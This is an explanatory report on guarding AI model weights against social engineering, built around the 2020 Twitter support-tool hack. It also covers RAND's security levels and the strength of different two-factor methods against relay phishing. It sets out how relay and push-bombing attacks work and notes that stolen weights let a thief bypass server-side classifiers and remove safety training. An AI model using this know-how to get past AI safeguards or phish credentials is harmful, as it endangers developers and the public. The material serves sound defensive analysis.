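# The 2020 Twitter compromise and the protection of AI model weights from social engineering

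## What are model weights, and why does it matter which employees can reach them?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, converts text into numbers and combines them with its weights through many multiplications and additions to guess what text should come next. To train the model, the developer runs huge quantities of text through it and adjusts the weights slightly whenever the guess is off. Nearly everything the trained model can do is stored in its weights, which the developer keeps as files. Anyone with a copy of those files can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

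Some employees of AI laboratories need access to model weights, or to the systems that hold them, to do their jobs. An outsider who cannot break in may try to use an employee's access instead. This happened at Twitter in July 2020, when callers posing as the company's IT department tricked employees into giving up their logins, then used internal support tools to take over prominent accounts. Support tools and model weights have little in common, but companies have to give some employees access to them, and both are dangerous in the wrong hands. How much can the Twitter case teach about guarding weights?

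### What a thief gets

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US policy research organization RAND, examines the theft of model weights and is the source of much of the field's vocabulary. AI companies have other valuable assets, such as training data, source code and the model's architecture (its structure before training begins), but the report concentrates on the weights because the money spent on everything else goes into producing them. It estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took thousands of GPU-years (a GPU-year is one specialized chip running for a year). Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

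A thief skips all of that and needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run the copy. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is roughly three-quarters of a word). The thief might be able to infer the architecture from the structure of the weights.

The developer's safeguards do not survive the theft, for two reasons. The first is that many of them run on the developer's servers and are not part of the model. When a customer uses a model over the internet, the prompt goes to those servers, where the developer can inspect it. When Anthropic tightened its protections for its model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described automated classifiers that monitor the model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Someone running a stolen copy on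 private machines bypasses the developer's servers, so the developer can't see or block their requests.

Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests. But further training can undo this. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that anyone who steals the weights can remove the safety training.

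A stolen copy of the weights is also useful immediately, without further research. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 study, compares weights with the techniques and know-how that go into building models. A stolen training recipe helps only a thief who has enough chips, data and engineers to use it. However, the researchers consider some techniques more strategically valuable than any single set of weights, because a good recipe improves every later model.

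Weights do have one property that favors the defender, their large size. RAND assumed in 2024 that a leading model's weights take up terabytes of storage and would keep growing, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. An engineer can remember an architecture or reveal a training trick in a short conversation, but nobody can memorize a weight file, and sending one over a network takes time.

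If the file gets out, the loss is permanent, because a developer cannot recall copies the way a social network can return a hijacked account to its owner. In 2024, RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of models that were among the most capable of their time, based on press reports about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. Some developers publish their weights on purpose, which leaves no reason to guard any particular copy, so the security problem exists only for models whose developers keep the weights closed.

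### Why laboratories cannot simply lock the weights away

A company could put a weight file on a disk in a vault, but then it would have no product and no research. RAND lists five settings in which developers have to protect a model while also using it:

- training;
- research on trained models, such as fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further for some purpose;
- internal deployment, where the company's own staff use the model;
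- public deployment, where customers send requests over the internet;
- on-premises deployment, where another organization runs the model itself.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the strictest level of protection, names four kinds of work that need direct access to the weights: training, fine-tuning, inference (running the model to produce answers) and mechanistic interpretability (studying how a model works internally). Interpretability researchers need this access because chatting with a model cannot show them which numbers inside it produce a given behavior.

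Systems need the weights to run, but according to RAND, most uses don't require anyone to have free read access to the whole file. A laboratory can put a restricted program between researchers and the weights. The program runs their experiments and returns the results without letting them copy the weights.

The experts RAND consulted disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorized to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls drastically, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND suggested that restricted programs of this sort ease the conflict between security and productivity. This seems right but incomplete, because the number of people with access means little without knowing what their access permits. For example, fifty people who can only submit experiments may pose less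 risk than five who can download the weights.

The argument assumes that the file exists only behind the restricted program. In May 2025 Thiergart said that weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though this would probably become less common. RAND makes the general point that a thief can take a less secure copy even if a system's security is otherwise comprehensive.

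### How an outsider borrows an employee's access

Privileged access is permission to use systems or data that most employees cannot. For example, a hotel receptionist can make a key to any room, while guests can open only their own. Twitter's account support tools required privileged access, as does the storage for model weights at an AI laboratory.

Social engineering means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access or information. For example, a caller might claim to work for your bank, say a thief is emptying your account right now, and ask for your card details to stop it. The caller doesn't exploit any flaw in the bank's software. RAND calls social engineering relatively cheap and low-risk for the attacker, which largely explains why it is so common.

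Phishing uses a false message to lure the reader into giving up a password. Spear-phishing is phishing aimed at chosen people and built on facts about them. A mass email reading "Dear customer, your account has a problem" is ordinary phishing. An email to a new employee that names their manager and their first day at work, and asks them to confirm their payroll login, is spear-phishing. The Twitter attackers did this by telephone, which is called phone spear-phishing. RAND notes that spear-phishing takes minimal investment per target and that attackers carry it out at scale.

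Two-factor authentication (2FA) requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code, a phone prompt or a security key. A bank uses it when it texts customers a six-digit code after they type their password. A thief who has only the password can't log in, but one who also persuades the customer to read out the code may be able to. RAND warns that slightly more advanced social engineering can overcome the most common forms of 2FA.

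A deceived insider is an employee whose access an attacker uses without the employee's knowledge. A malicious insider knowingly misuses their access, whether for personal reasons, for money or under pressure. A login check may not distinguish between the two, because the name and password are genuine in both cases.

### RAND's list of attacks and its five levels

RAND's 2024 report lists social engineering as one of 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at the weights. The list draws on published cases and on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government information security specialists. RAND included a method if it found evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

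The 38 vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorized code on the company's machines;
- compromising existing credentials, meaning passwords, keys and the like;
- undermining the access control system itself;
- bypassing the security system altogether, for instance by finding a less protected copy;
- attacks specific to AI, such as training an imitation on the model's answers;
- reaching data or networks that are normally out of reach, for instance by eavesdropping;
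- physical access, up to armed break-in and military takeover;
- attacks through suppliers;
- human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job.

Deceiving an employee into giving up a login belongs under credentials, next to password guessing, while bribing the same employee belongs under human intelligence. The Twitter case therefore bears directly on only a small part of RAND's list, and a laboratory that fully protected itself against that kind of attack would still be vulnerable to the others. RAND says that extra investment against one category does not make up for a gap in another. But it also says that a stolen login is sometimes the whole attack and sometimes a step toward a more advanced one, so the case is somewhat more relevant than one entry out of 38 would suggest.

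RAND's scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each matched to the class of attacker a defense should stop, because no company can defend equally well against a teenager and a foreign intelligence service. RAND defines the classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions unchanged.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Upper size of one operation |
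|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
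| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, plus state resources |

To decide which protections belong at which level, RAND asked its experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method against an average technology company with only basic defenses. Scores ran from 1 (low feasibility) to 5. RAND placed each protection against a method at the lowest level where the matching attackers scored above 1 for that method, then adjusted the placements in further rounds with the experts. The levels are cumulative, so a laboratory at SL3 has everything that SL1 and SL2 require.

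RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would stop everybody to thinking that no system could ever seriously hinder a top state operation. RAND is accordingly more cautious about SL5. It says a system at SL1 through SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, whereas one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable. It describes the levels as a rough guide for security teams, not a complete standard.

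The levels have nonetheless become the common yardstick. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues takes its name and goal from the top level, and RAND's July 2026 follow-up kept the scheme. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a December 2026 Financial Times report on security reviews that used the scheme to rate laboratories.

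The step from SL2 to SL3 is the most relevant to a comparison with Twitter. SL3 is meant to stop insiders and SL2 is not, although RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. SL3 calls for fewer people with authorized access, and for programs that let those people work with the weights while making the file hard to copy. RAND notes that such measures also reduce the risk from outsiders who pose as insiders, such as a caller who has tricked an employee into giving up a login. That caller may have no more money than the attackers in the first two rows of the table, but has some of the access listed there for an insider.

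## How did callers get into Twitter's support tools in July 2020?

On the afternoon of July 14, 2020, callers claiming to be from Twitter's IT help desk phoned several employees. They deceived one employee to get inside the company's network, then used what they found there to deceive others who had more access. About 24 hours later, tweets promising to send back double any bitcoin received appeared on the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden, Elon Musk and Apple.

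Most of the public record comes from two investigations. Twitter (2020) described the attack in posts on July 18 and July 30. The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates some of the cryptocurrency companies whose accounts the attackers hijacked, opened an inquiry on July 16 and published its findings that October. The two investigations agree on the main sequence of events, but they are probably not fully independent, since the regulator worked from interviews and documents, some of which presumably came from Twitter.

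### What the support tools could do

Twitter's support staff used internal tools to review content and help people who could not get into their accounts. According to BTW Media's *The console behind the public conversation*, a July 2026 reconstruction that relies heavily on the regulator's report, staff could see an account's email address, phone number and login IP address (the network address of the user's connection). Authorized employees could also change the email address, reset the password and turn two-factor authentication on or off.

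Anyone with those powers can transfer an account to a new owner. A strong password would have done little to protect Obama's account, because an employee with the right permissions could replace it.

### The calls and the false login page

Twitter's staff had been working from home since March because of the pandemic. They reached internal systems through a virtual private network (VPN), software that connects a home computer to a company's network, and often had trouble with it. The callers claimed to be following up on a VPN problem, so to employees who really had one, the call seemed to come from the department they would expect to hear from. The callers also knew personal details about the employees. CPO Magazine's *July Twitter Hack Began With Stolen VPN Credentials* suggests that they took these from LinkedIn and similar public sites.

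TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure* quotes the regulator as saying that the caller then tried to send the employee to a fake page that looked identical to Twitter's VPN login and had a similar web address. While the employee typed a username and password there, the attackers entered them on the real site. The real site then sent the employee a prompt to confirm the login, and some employees approved it. Nothing looked wrong to them, because they were logging in themselves and the prompt could not show that someone else was too.

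Published accounts of this step differ. SecurityWeek's *Twitter Hack* calls the prompt fake, and Wired's *How Twitter Survived Its Biggest Hack* (2020) says employees typed authentication codes into the false site. The regulator, as quoted by TechTarget, describes a notification triggered by the attackers' login, which makes the prompt genuine. In every version, the attackers needed the employee's help during the call.

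In *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release of New York State Department of Financial*, Cooley (2020) reports that four employees gave up their logins. Wired guessed four, six or eight. Four seems the better figure because it comes from a summary of the regulator's investigation, and the regulator could issue subpoenas.

According to Wired, many more employees reported the calls to the security team and went back to work. Attackers who can phone as many employees as they like can succeed even if most of them hang up. Twitter's incident responders were already looking into suspicious calls and logins before the attackers took over the first cryptocurrency company's account, BTW Media reports, but they did not stop the attack in time. TechTarget adds that the regulator did not specify what the team did with the warnings.

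### From the first victim to the support tools

The first employee whose login the attackers captured had no permission to use the account tools. But the login also opened Twitter's internal websites, where the attackers read pages explaining how to get to other applications. Without that access, the attack might have stalled. Twitter similarly reported that the attackers used the early logins to learn about its processes, and that this knowledge let them target employees who did have access to the tools.

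SecurityWeek reports that on July 15 the attackers targeted those employees, some of whom handled sensitive legal requests from around the world. The callers now had the advantage of knowing whom to call, and CPO Magazine says they used the same VPN story again.

It isn't clear when the attackers first reached the tools. SecurityWeek says they began discussing the sale of usernames soon after they could take over accounts, and those discussions began at about 3 a.m. Eastern time. Yet Wired describes reports of phishing calls filtering through the company mid-morning on the West Coast, some ten hours later. The callers may have kept calling after their first success. BTW Media notes that neither the full chronology of the calls nor the number of people the attackers tried is public.

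### The afternoon of July 15

The attackers did not begin with celebrities. They first went after "OG" accounts (short for "original gangster"), whose very short usernames collectors will pay for. The bitcoin scam came later. SecureWorld (2020) and BTW Media both give clock times from the regulator's report:

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 14, afternoon | Callers start phoning Twitter employees |
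| July 15, about 3 to 10 a.m. | The attackers discuss taking over and selling OG usernames in online chats |
| Just before 2 p.m. | They post pictures of an internal Twitter tool from hijacked OG accounts |
| 2:16 p.m. | They start asking for bitcoin in private messages from a cryptocurrency trader's account |
| 3:18 p.m. | They tweet the scam from the account of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange |
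| 3:26 to 4:12 p.m. | They hijack ten cryptocurrency-related accounts |
| 4:17 to 6:05 p.m. | They tweet from the accounts of politicians, celebrities and large companies |
| 5:45 p.m. | Twitter publicly acknowledges a security incident |
| 6:18 p.m. | Twitter starts blocking many verified accounts from tweeting or changing passwords |
| 6:59 p.m. | The regulator tells cryptocurrency companies to block the scam's payment addresses |
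| 8:41 p.m. | Twitter says most accounts can tweet again |

The attackers advertised their access before they used it on anyone famous. More than four hours passed between the first public pictures of the tool and Twitter's block on verified accounts.

CPO Magazine reports that Twitter had cut off the attackers' access by 8:41 p.m., while BTW Media reports that Twitter announced at that time that tweeting was back. Both may be right. The last high-profile scam tweet had already gone out at about 6:05 p.m.

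To contain the attack, Twitter limited or revoked its employees' access to internal systems, since it could not immediately tell which logins to trust. It also stopped legitimate users, along with hijacked accounts, from tweeting. The US National Weather Service was unable to tweet a tornado advisory, according to BTW Media, which cites Wired's reporting.

### What the attackers got

Twitter's final count was 130 targeted accounts. The attackers tweeted from 45 of them, opened the private message inboxes of 36, including that of an elected official in the Netherlands, and downloaded the stored data of seven. An account may be in more than one of these groups. Twitter had said on July 18 that data was downloaded from "up to eight" accounts, none of them verified.

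The attackers requested data from 52 more accounts but never received it. CPO Magazine attributes this to a Twitter policy of manually verifying such requests. If that is correct, the policy is the clearest example in the episode of a control that worked after the attackers had the tools. It worked because the employee login they had stolen was not enough to complete the request.

The regulator put the stolen bitcoin at a little over $118,000. Axios' *Mastermind behind Twitter cryptocurrency hack sentenced to three years* (2021) reported 12.86 bitcoin, worth about $117,440 on the day, for the wallet linked to the scam. Victims may have lost less. According to BTW Media, Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that about $120,000 arrived at three addresses, but roughly $20,000 of it came from an address the attackers probably controlled. Scammers commonly send themselves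 money this way to make a scam look popular.

Four cryptocurrency companies told the regulator that they had blocked attempted payments worth about $1.347 million, more than eleven times what the attackers received. Coinbase blocked nearly all of that amount by stopping around 5,670 transfers from its customers.

These figures don't measure what the attackers could have done with the access. They had it for an afternoon and used it for a crude scam, but they could have used the same tools to post false statements as a presidential candidate or move a company's share price. The regulator stressed this risk, with an election weeks away.

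### Did someone at Twitter help?

The first widely reported explanation was that an employee had sold access. On the day of the attack, Motherboard (2020) published claims from two anonymous sources who had taken over accounts. One said a Twitter "rep" had done all the work for them, and the other said they had paid the insider.

The story was believable at the time because a customer support worker had briefly deleted Donald Trump's account in 2017, and the US Justice Department had charged two former employees with spying on users for Saudi Arabia. *Sources Say More Than 1,000 People at Twitter Had Ability to Aid* (Menn, Paul and Satter, 2020) also quoted a researcher who had seen forum users boast about cooperative Twitter employees since at least 2017.

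But the regulator found no evidence that any employee had knowingly helped. According to Krebs on Security, the people who obtained OG accounts that day got them from someone using the name "Kirk", who claimed to work at Twitter. Motherboard added on August 3 that, according to court documents, one of the hackers selling access had posed as a Twitter employee to the others. The buyers may well have believed they were paying an insider, which would explain what Motherboard's sources said. The four employees were deceived, and little remains to support the bribery theory.

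Another early theory was that Kirk had found the logins in Twitter's internal Slack, a workplace messaging service. The New York Times reported it, and a post in the forum thread *A timeline of Wednesday's epic Twitter hack* quotes that report. The newspaper's source was Joseph O'Connor, who was repeating what other hackers had told him. Neither Twitter's account nor the published summaries of the regulator's findings support the theory. The attackers did read internal pages, so the rumor may be a garbled description of that stage.

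"Kirk" was Graham Ivan Clark of Tampa, Florida, who was 17 when police arrested him about two weeks after the attack. Clark, who had faced thirty counts, pleaded guilty in March 2021 and admitted he was behind the scheme (Lyngaas, *Twitter hacker pleads guilty, sentenced to 3 years*). He received three years in a juvenile facility followed by three years of probation, the maximum under the state's youthful offender law, according to the Florida public radio station WUSF (2021).

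O'Connor, a British citizen, received five years in federal prison in June 2023. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses* describes many other crimes, including a $794,000 cryptocurrency theft, extortion and stalking, so the sentence is weak evidence of how seriously the court took the Twitter attack. At Twitter, O'Connor was a customer who discussed buying access to several accounts and agreed to pay $10,000 for one. Federal prosecutors also charged Mason Sheppard of the United Kingdom and Nima Fazeli of Orlando, Florida, in July 2020, but those charges are allegations, and the two cases add nothing to what is established about how the callers got in.

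### How many people could use the tools

The attackers needed to deceive only a few of the many people who had access to Twitter's support tools. Two former employees told Menn and colleagues that more than 1,000 staff and contractors could use tools that changed account settings and handed control of accounts to others. Some of them worked for outside firms such as Cognizant. Twitter declined to comment on that number.

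A few days later, a Twitter spokeswoman confirmed a higher figure of 1,500 full-time employees and contractors who worked on overseeing user accounts (Robertson, Mehrotra and Wagner, 2020, *Twitter’s Security Woes Included Broad Access to User Accounts*). The two figures may not describe exactly the same group, since the 1,500 included content reviewers as well as people who reset accounts. The privileged group probably numbered between 1,000 and 1,500. The spokeswoman said that these workers had only the tools their jobs required, and that Twitter had no sign that its outside partners had played a part in the attack.

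Former security employees told Robertson and colleagues that in 2017 and 2018 some contractors made a game of looking up celebrities, including Beyoncé, and tracking their approximate locations. Twitter logged this kind of access, so the contractors filed bogus help requests about the accounts and assigned the requests to themselves, which made the access look legitimate in the log. Twitter disputed the former employees' description of its oversight.

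After a worker deleted Trump's account in 2017, Twitter allowed far fewer people to access the accounts of national leaders. Menn and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the attackers hijacked Biden's account and not Trump's, though nobody has shown that they tried Trump's account and failed. If Menn and colleagues are right, a restriction that Twitter adopted because of a malicious insider also protected Trump's account from outsiders who deceived insiders.

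### What the regulator blamed

The regulator called the attackers unsophisticated and blamed much of their success on Twitter's weaknesses. Cooley's summary lists inadequate access controls and security monitoring, and the lack of a chief information security officer. That post had been empty since December 2019. CPO Magazine adds that Twitter had introduced no new security controls after March, when its staff began working from home and the regulator warned the companies it supervises about the risks of remote work. The regulator also proposed new oversight for large social media companies.

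Of these failings, the empty post probably explains the least, since the excessive access predated the vacancy. Robertson and colleagues report that security staff raised the problem of insider access with Twitter's board almost every year from 2015 to 2019, when someone did hold the job, but other priorities took precedence. Some people familiar with those presentations said the presentations had not always described the matter as urgent, so the board may have failed to recognize a warning rather than ignored one.

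Weak monitoring mattered more on the day of the attack. BTW Media reports that the regulator concluded better monitoring could have caught the unusual activity sooner or ended the risky sessions. Each action might have looked normal by itself, because support staff reset passwords all the time, but it was much less normal for the same few logins to change one famous account after another. Twitter's logs had improved by 2020, but Menn and colleagues point out that logs only help investigators afterwards unless someone reviews them constantly or they trigger an alarm.

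Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, had already conceded much of this a week after the attack, when he told investors that the company "fell behind" on protecting employees from social engineering and on restricting its internal tools. When the regulator's report came out, CyberScoop's *New York regulator faults Twitter for lax security measures* carried a statement in which a Twitter spokesperson did not dispute the findings and pointed to the improvements the company had announced in September.

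### What Twitter changed

Twitter began with emergency measures. It sharply limited access to its internal tools and warned that it would be slower to answer support requests, handle reported tweets and process developers' applications. Employees had to prove who they were and change their passwords in front of their managers, according to Engadget's *Twitter's changes since the June attack include requiring security keys*. This was a sensible precaution because the attackers had got in by impersonating Twitter's IT department, and employees would otherwise have had little reason to trust a message telling them to reset their passwords.

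In September 2020 Twitter described longer-term changes. It tightened checks on employees with access, required specific justifications for opening customer data, and extended its monitoring to suspicious logins. It also added two mandatory training sessions for people who could see non-public information, and hired a chief information security officer, Rinki Sethi.

Twitter's most concrete change was the move to security keys, small physical devices for logging in that do not work on a fake site. Twitter had begun the move before the attack and sped it up afterward. TechTarget's *Twitter details internal Yubico security key rollout* and InfoQ (2021) summarize the account Twitter gave a year later. The company shipped keys to 5,500 employees around the world and let them register the keys while the old login methods still worked. It then switched off the old methods for its internal systems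 on a date it had announced a month earlier. About 90% of employees had registered by that day, and the rest did so within a month as they returned from vacation or leave.

The migration took less than three months, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That is quick for a company with staff in many countries during a pandemic, and it suggests that Twitter could have done it before July 2020. Each recipient got two keys, one of them a spare in case the other was lost. TechTarget and InfoQ mention only employees, so it is unclear whether contractors, who made up part of the support workforce, also got keys.

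A security key makes it harder for an outsider to log in as an employee, but it doesn't limit how much that employee can access, which was the subject of the next dispute.

### Zatko's complaint

After the July attack, Dorsey recruited Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by "Mudge", because of the breach, and Zatko became Twitter's head of security in November 2020. Twitter's next chief executive, Parag Agrawal, fired him in January 2022. That July, Zatko filed a complaint with US regulators and the Justice Department, and it became public in August.

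Fortune (2022) reported Zatko's allegation that around half of Twitter's 7,000 employees had access to sensitive user data, with little monitoring of what they did with it. Zatko told the Senate that September that more than 4,000 engineers had access to user data and that engineers could "tweet as anybody", according to *Twitter Whistleblower* (2022) from Senator Josh Hawley's office. He was mostly describing engineers, not the 1,000 to 1,500 people in support and content review. The engineers could reach the data through the systems they built and maintained, without using the support tools. If the allegation was accurate, Twitter had a second, larger group with privileged access, which the 2020 attackers did not need.

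Good Morning America reported that Twitter called the complaint a "false narrative" and said it had fired Zatko for ineffective leadership and poor performance. Zatko's lawyers rejected that description. A fired executive has a motive to discredit a former employer. The San Mateo Daily Journal also noted that many of the claims were uncorroborated and that the complaint included no documents to support them.

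People at Twitter partly supported the allegation about access, however. They told Platformer, for its article *Mudge blows the whistle on Twitter*, that about half of the staff had once had access to critical systems, but that the company had begun to narrow that access around 2018 and now audited it more regularly. So both sides accepted that access had been very broad, but they disagreed about how much of it remained by 2022.

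They also disagreed about whether Twitter could tell who had viewed which data. Platformer's sources said that the company had logged all such access even before 2018. Zatko (2022), in *Questions for the Record*, a set of written answers to senators, said that Twitter generally could not know whether an employee had misused user data, because it kept too few logs or did not monitor them enough. He recalled asking several times who had accessed particular data and being told there was no way to find out. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a company can keep extensive logs and still be unable to determine from them who viewed particular data. The contractors who looked up Beyoncé had also left records, which were help requests they had invented.

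## Why did two-factor authentication fail, and which kinds would have held?

Twitter's VPN required a second factor after the password, and the callers got past it without exploiting any software flaw. They used a relay attack, in which a fake login page passes what the victim enters to the real site while it is still valid. Security keys can stop a relay attack even when the victim is completely fooled, but the most common kinds of two-factor authentication cannot, even when set up correctly.

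### How a relay attack gets past the second factor

A second factor stops a thief who has only the password. In a relay attack, the employee supplies the missing proof:

1. The employee types a username and password into the false page.
2. The attacker enters them on the real site, which accepts them and asks for a second proof.
3. The employee expects this request, because they think they are logging in, so they type the code or approve the prompt.
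4. The attacker enters the code on the real site. If the employee approved a prompt instead, the attacker has nothing left to do, because the approval applies to the login already open on the attacker's screen.
5. The real site lets the attacker in.

The real site receives a correct password and a correct second proof, as it would in a legitimate login. Neither indicates which page the employee was looking at, so the site cannot distinguish a login started by the attacker from one started by the employee.

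Twitter's attackers did this by hand, but criminals can now rent software for it. *Phishing kits adapt to the script of callers* (2026), from Okta, a company that runs login systems for other companies, describes kits built for people who phish by telephone. Okta found that callers can change the page a victim sees during the call to match what they say next, such as a request to approve a prompt.

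### What each second factor proves

*Implementing Phishing-Resistant MFA* (2022), published by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, ranks common methods of multi-factor authentication (MFA) by the attacks they are vulnerable to. MFA requires two or more kinds of proof to log in.

A code sent by text message proves only that someone can read messages sent to the employee's number, and that person may not be the employee. In a SIM swap, attackers persuade the phone company to move the number to a SIM card they control. Attackers can also intercept messages through weaknesses in SS7, a protocol that phone networks use to communicate with each other.

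The companies that carry text codes are another weak point. Okta used Twilio as one of two carriers for its customers' codes. When attackers broke into Twilio in 2022, Okta had to switch to the other carrier, according to Okta's *Detecting Scatter Swine*. CISA recommends text codes only as a last resort.

An authenticator app regularly computes a new code from a secret it shares with the site. A correct code proves that the person entering it has the app or just got the code from someone who does. The code isn't sent over the phone network, so an attacker can't intercept it with a SIM swap. But the employee still has to type the code, and may type it into a fake login page.

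The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the rules for logins to federal systems. Its current guidance, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), does not count any method based on typing in a code as phishing-resistant, because typing does not tie the code to a particular login session. It also puts codes sent over the phone network in a separate "restricted" category. An organization that uses them has to accept the risk, offer an alternative and plan for a replacement.

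**Phone prompts.** The site sends a notification to an app, and the employee taps "approve". The tap proves that someone had the phone, but not which login they meant to approve. Prompts also allow push bombing, in which an attacker who already has the password triggers prompt after prompt until the employee approves one by accident or to make them stop. Push bombing featured in 14% of the social engineering incidents in Verizon's 2025 breach report (DomainTools, 2025).

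With **number matching**, the login screen shows a number, and the employee has to type it into the app to approve the login. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) recommends this to companies that cannot yet move to something stronger. Number matching largely stops push bombing, because an employee who isn't looking at a login screen has no number to type.

Number matching doesn't stop a relay attack, because the attacker has the real login screen open and can copy the number onto the false page or read it to the victim over the phone.

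| Second factor | What it proves | Stops a relay attack? | Stops push bombing? | Stops SIM swaps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text code | Someone can read messages sent to the number | No | Not applicable | No |
| App code | Someone knows the app's current code | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| Phone prompt | Someone tapped "approve" on the phone | No | No | Yes |
| Prompt with number matching | Someone typed the login screen's number into the app | No | Yes | Yes |
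| Security key or passkey | The employee's key signed a request from the real site's address | Yes | Yes | Yes |

CISA ranks text codes lowest, plain push prompts above them, and app codes and number matching higher still. That order makes sense for attacks in general, but these methods offer nearly the same protection when an attacker is on the phone with an employee. An employee who trusts the caller will type a number as readily as tap a button. If Twitter had used number matching in July 2020, the callers would probably have needed only to tell employees which number to type.

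### How a security key login works

Security keys follow WebAuthn, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the technical standards that browsers follow. The latest version is *Web Authentication* (2026). A chip in a phone or laptop can do the same job as a separate security key, and the login credential that either holds is often called a passkey.

The method relies on a pair of matching numbers, a private key and a public key. The private key can sign data, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one, so an attacker who steals the public key stored by a site can't use it to forge signatures.

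A login works like this:

1. When the employee registers, the security key creates a new key pair for that site alone. It keeps the private key, and the site's server stores the public key with the employee's account.
2. At each later login, the server sends a challenge, which is a fresh random number. In W3C's sample code it is 32 bytes long, far too long to guess.
3. The employee's browser adds the address of the page that is actually open and passes the request to the security key.
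4. The security key looks for a private key belonging to that site. If it finds one, it waits for the employee to touch it, enter a PIN or give a fingerprint, and then produces a signature that covers both the challenge and the address.
5. The server checks that the challenge is the one it just sent, that the address is its own, and that the signature matches the stored public key.

The challenge prevents an attacker from replaying a recorded login, and the address prevents the relay. *Web Authentication* explains that every login response includes the full address of the site that asked for it, and that the signature covers this address. Servers also check the address at registration. Microsoft's passkey-handling code, *DefaultPasskeyHandler.cs*, for example, compares the challenge and then the address before it accepts a new passkey.

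Suppose a company, Acme, has its VPN login page at vpn.acme.example, and an attacker has built a copy at acme-vpn.example. Dana, an employee, has already registered a security key with the real site. A caller persuades Dana to open the copy and type a password. The attacker enters the password on the real site and receives a challenge, say 7391. The fake page then sends Dana's browser a request for the security key to sign 7391.

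If the page requests a signature for its own address, acme-vpn.example, Dana's security key produces nothing because it has no private key for that address. If the page requests a signature for acme.example instead, the browser blocks the request because acme.example doesn't match the page's real address.

The attacker could also persuade Dana to register the security key with the false site. The security key would then create a new key pair for acme-vpn.example and could sign 7391 with it. But if the attacker forwarded this answer, Acme's server would find the wrong address in the signed data, and the signature wouldn't match the public key it stored for Dana. Correcting the address wouldn't help, because the signature covers the address and would no longer match the changed data.

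A six-digit code has no such protection, because it is the same whichever page Dana types it into. Dana can also read a code out over the phone, which isn't possible with a signature.

Dana never has to notice that the address is wrong. Temoshok and colleagues' definition of a phishing-resistant login requires it to protect users without relying on their vigilance. That matters because the attackers phoned many Twitter employees and needed only a few to believe them.

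The guarantee holds only while the site's owner controls its address. Browsers recognize a site by its certificate, a digital document that confirms its address, and an attacker who fraudulently obtained a certificate for acme.example might be able to pose as the real site. Temoshok and colleagues therefore consider it more secure to also tie the signature to the particular encrypted connection, so that the attacker cannot reuse it on another. US government smart cards work this way. CISA warns that they require very mature identity management and that fewer everyday services support them, which is probably why most companies choose security keys.

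### Twilio and Cloudflare

The closest thing to a natural experiment on whether security keys work came in the summer of 2022, when employees of Twilio and Cloudflare received similar text messages within weeks of each other. Twilio sells messaging and calling services to other businesses, and Cloudflare protects and speeds up websites. Cloudflare found signs on the attackers' server that Twilio was also a target.

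Twilio's *Incident Report* (2022) describes how attackers posing as the IT department sent hundreds of messages to current and former employees in mid-July. The messages linked to imitations of Twilio's login page. Some employees entered their login details, which the attackers used to open internal administrative tools and view customer data.

Twilio noticed the intrusion on August 4 and last saw the attackers active on August 9. It counted about 125 affected customers on August 10, 163 two weeks later, and 209 in its final update in October, out of a total of more than 270,000. The attackers also got into the accounts of 93 of the roughly 75 million people who used Authy, Twilio's authenticator app.

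At least 76 Cloudflare employees received messages in less than a minute on July 20. Including messages to employees' relatives, the total was more than 100 (Cloudflare, 2022). The attackers had registered the false site's address less than 40 minutes earlier, too recently for Cloudflare's monitoring to detect it. Three employees entered their passwords. The attackers tried those passwords on the real login page but could not get past the security key that Cloudflare required for every application.

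The two companies differed in other ways too. Cloudflare's staff began reporting the messages almost at once, and its security team warned everyone within about eight minutes. Twilio has not published how many of its employees responded, and it did not name their second factor in its report. Cloudflare sells some of the security products it credited, so it had a commercial reason to present the incident this way.
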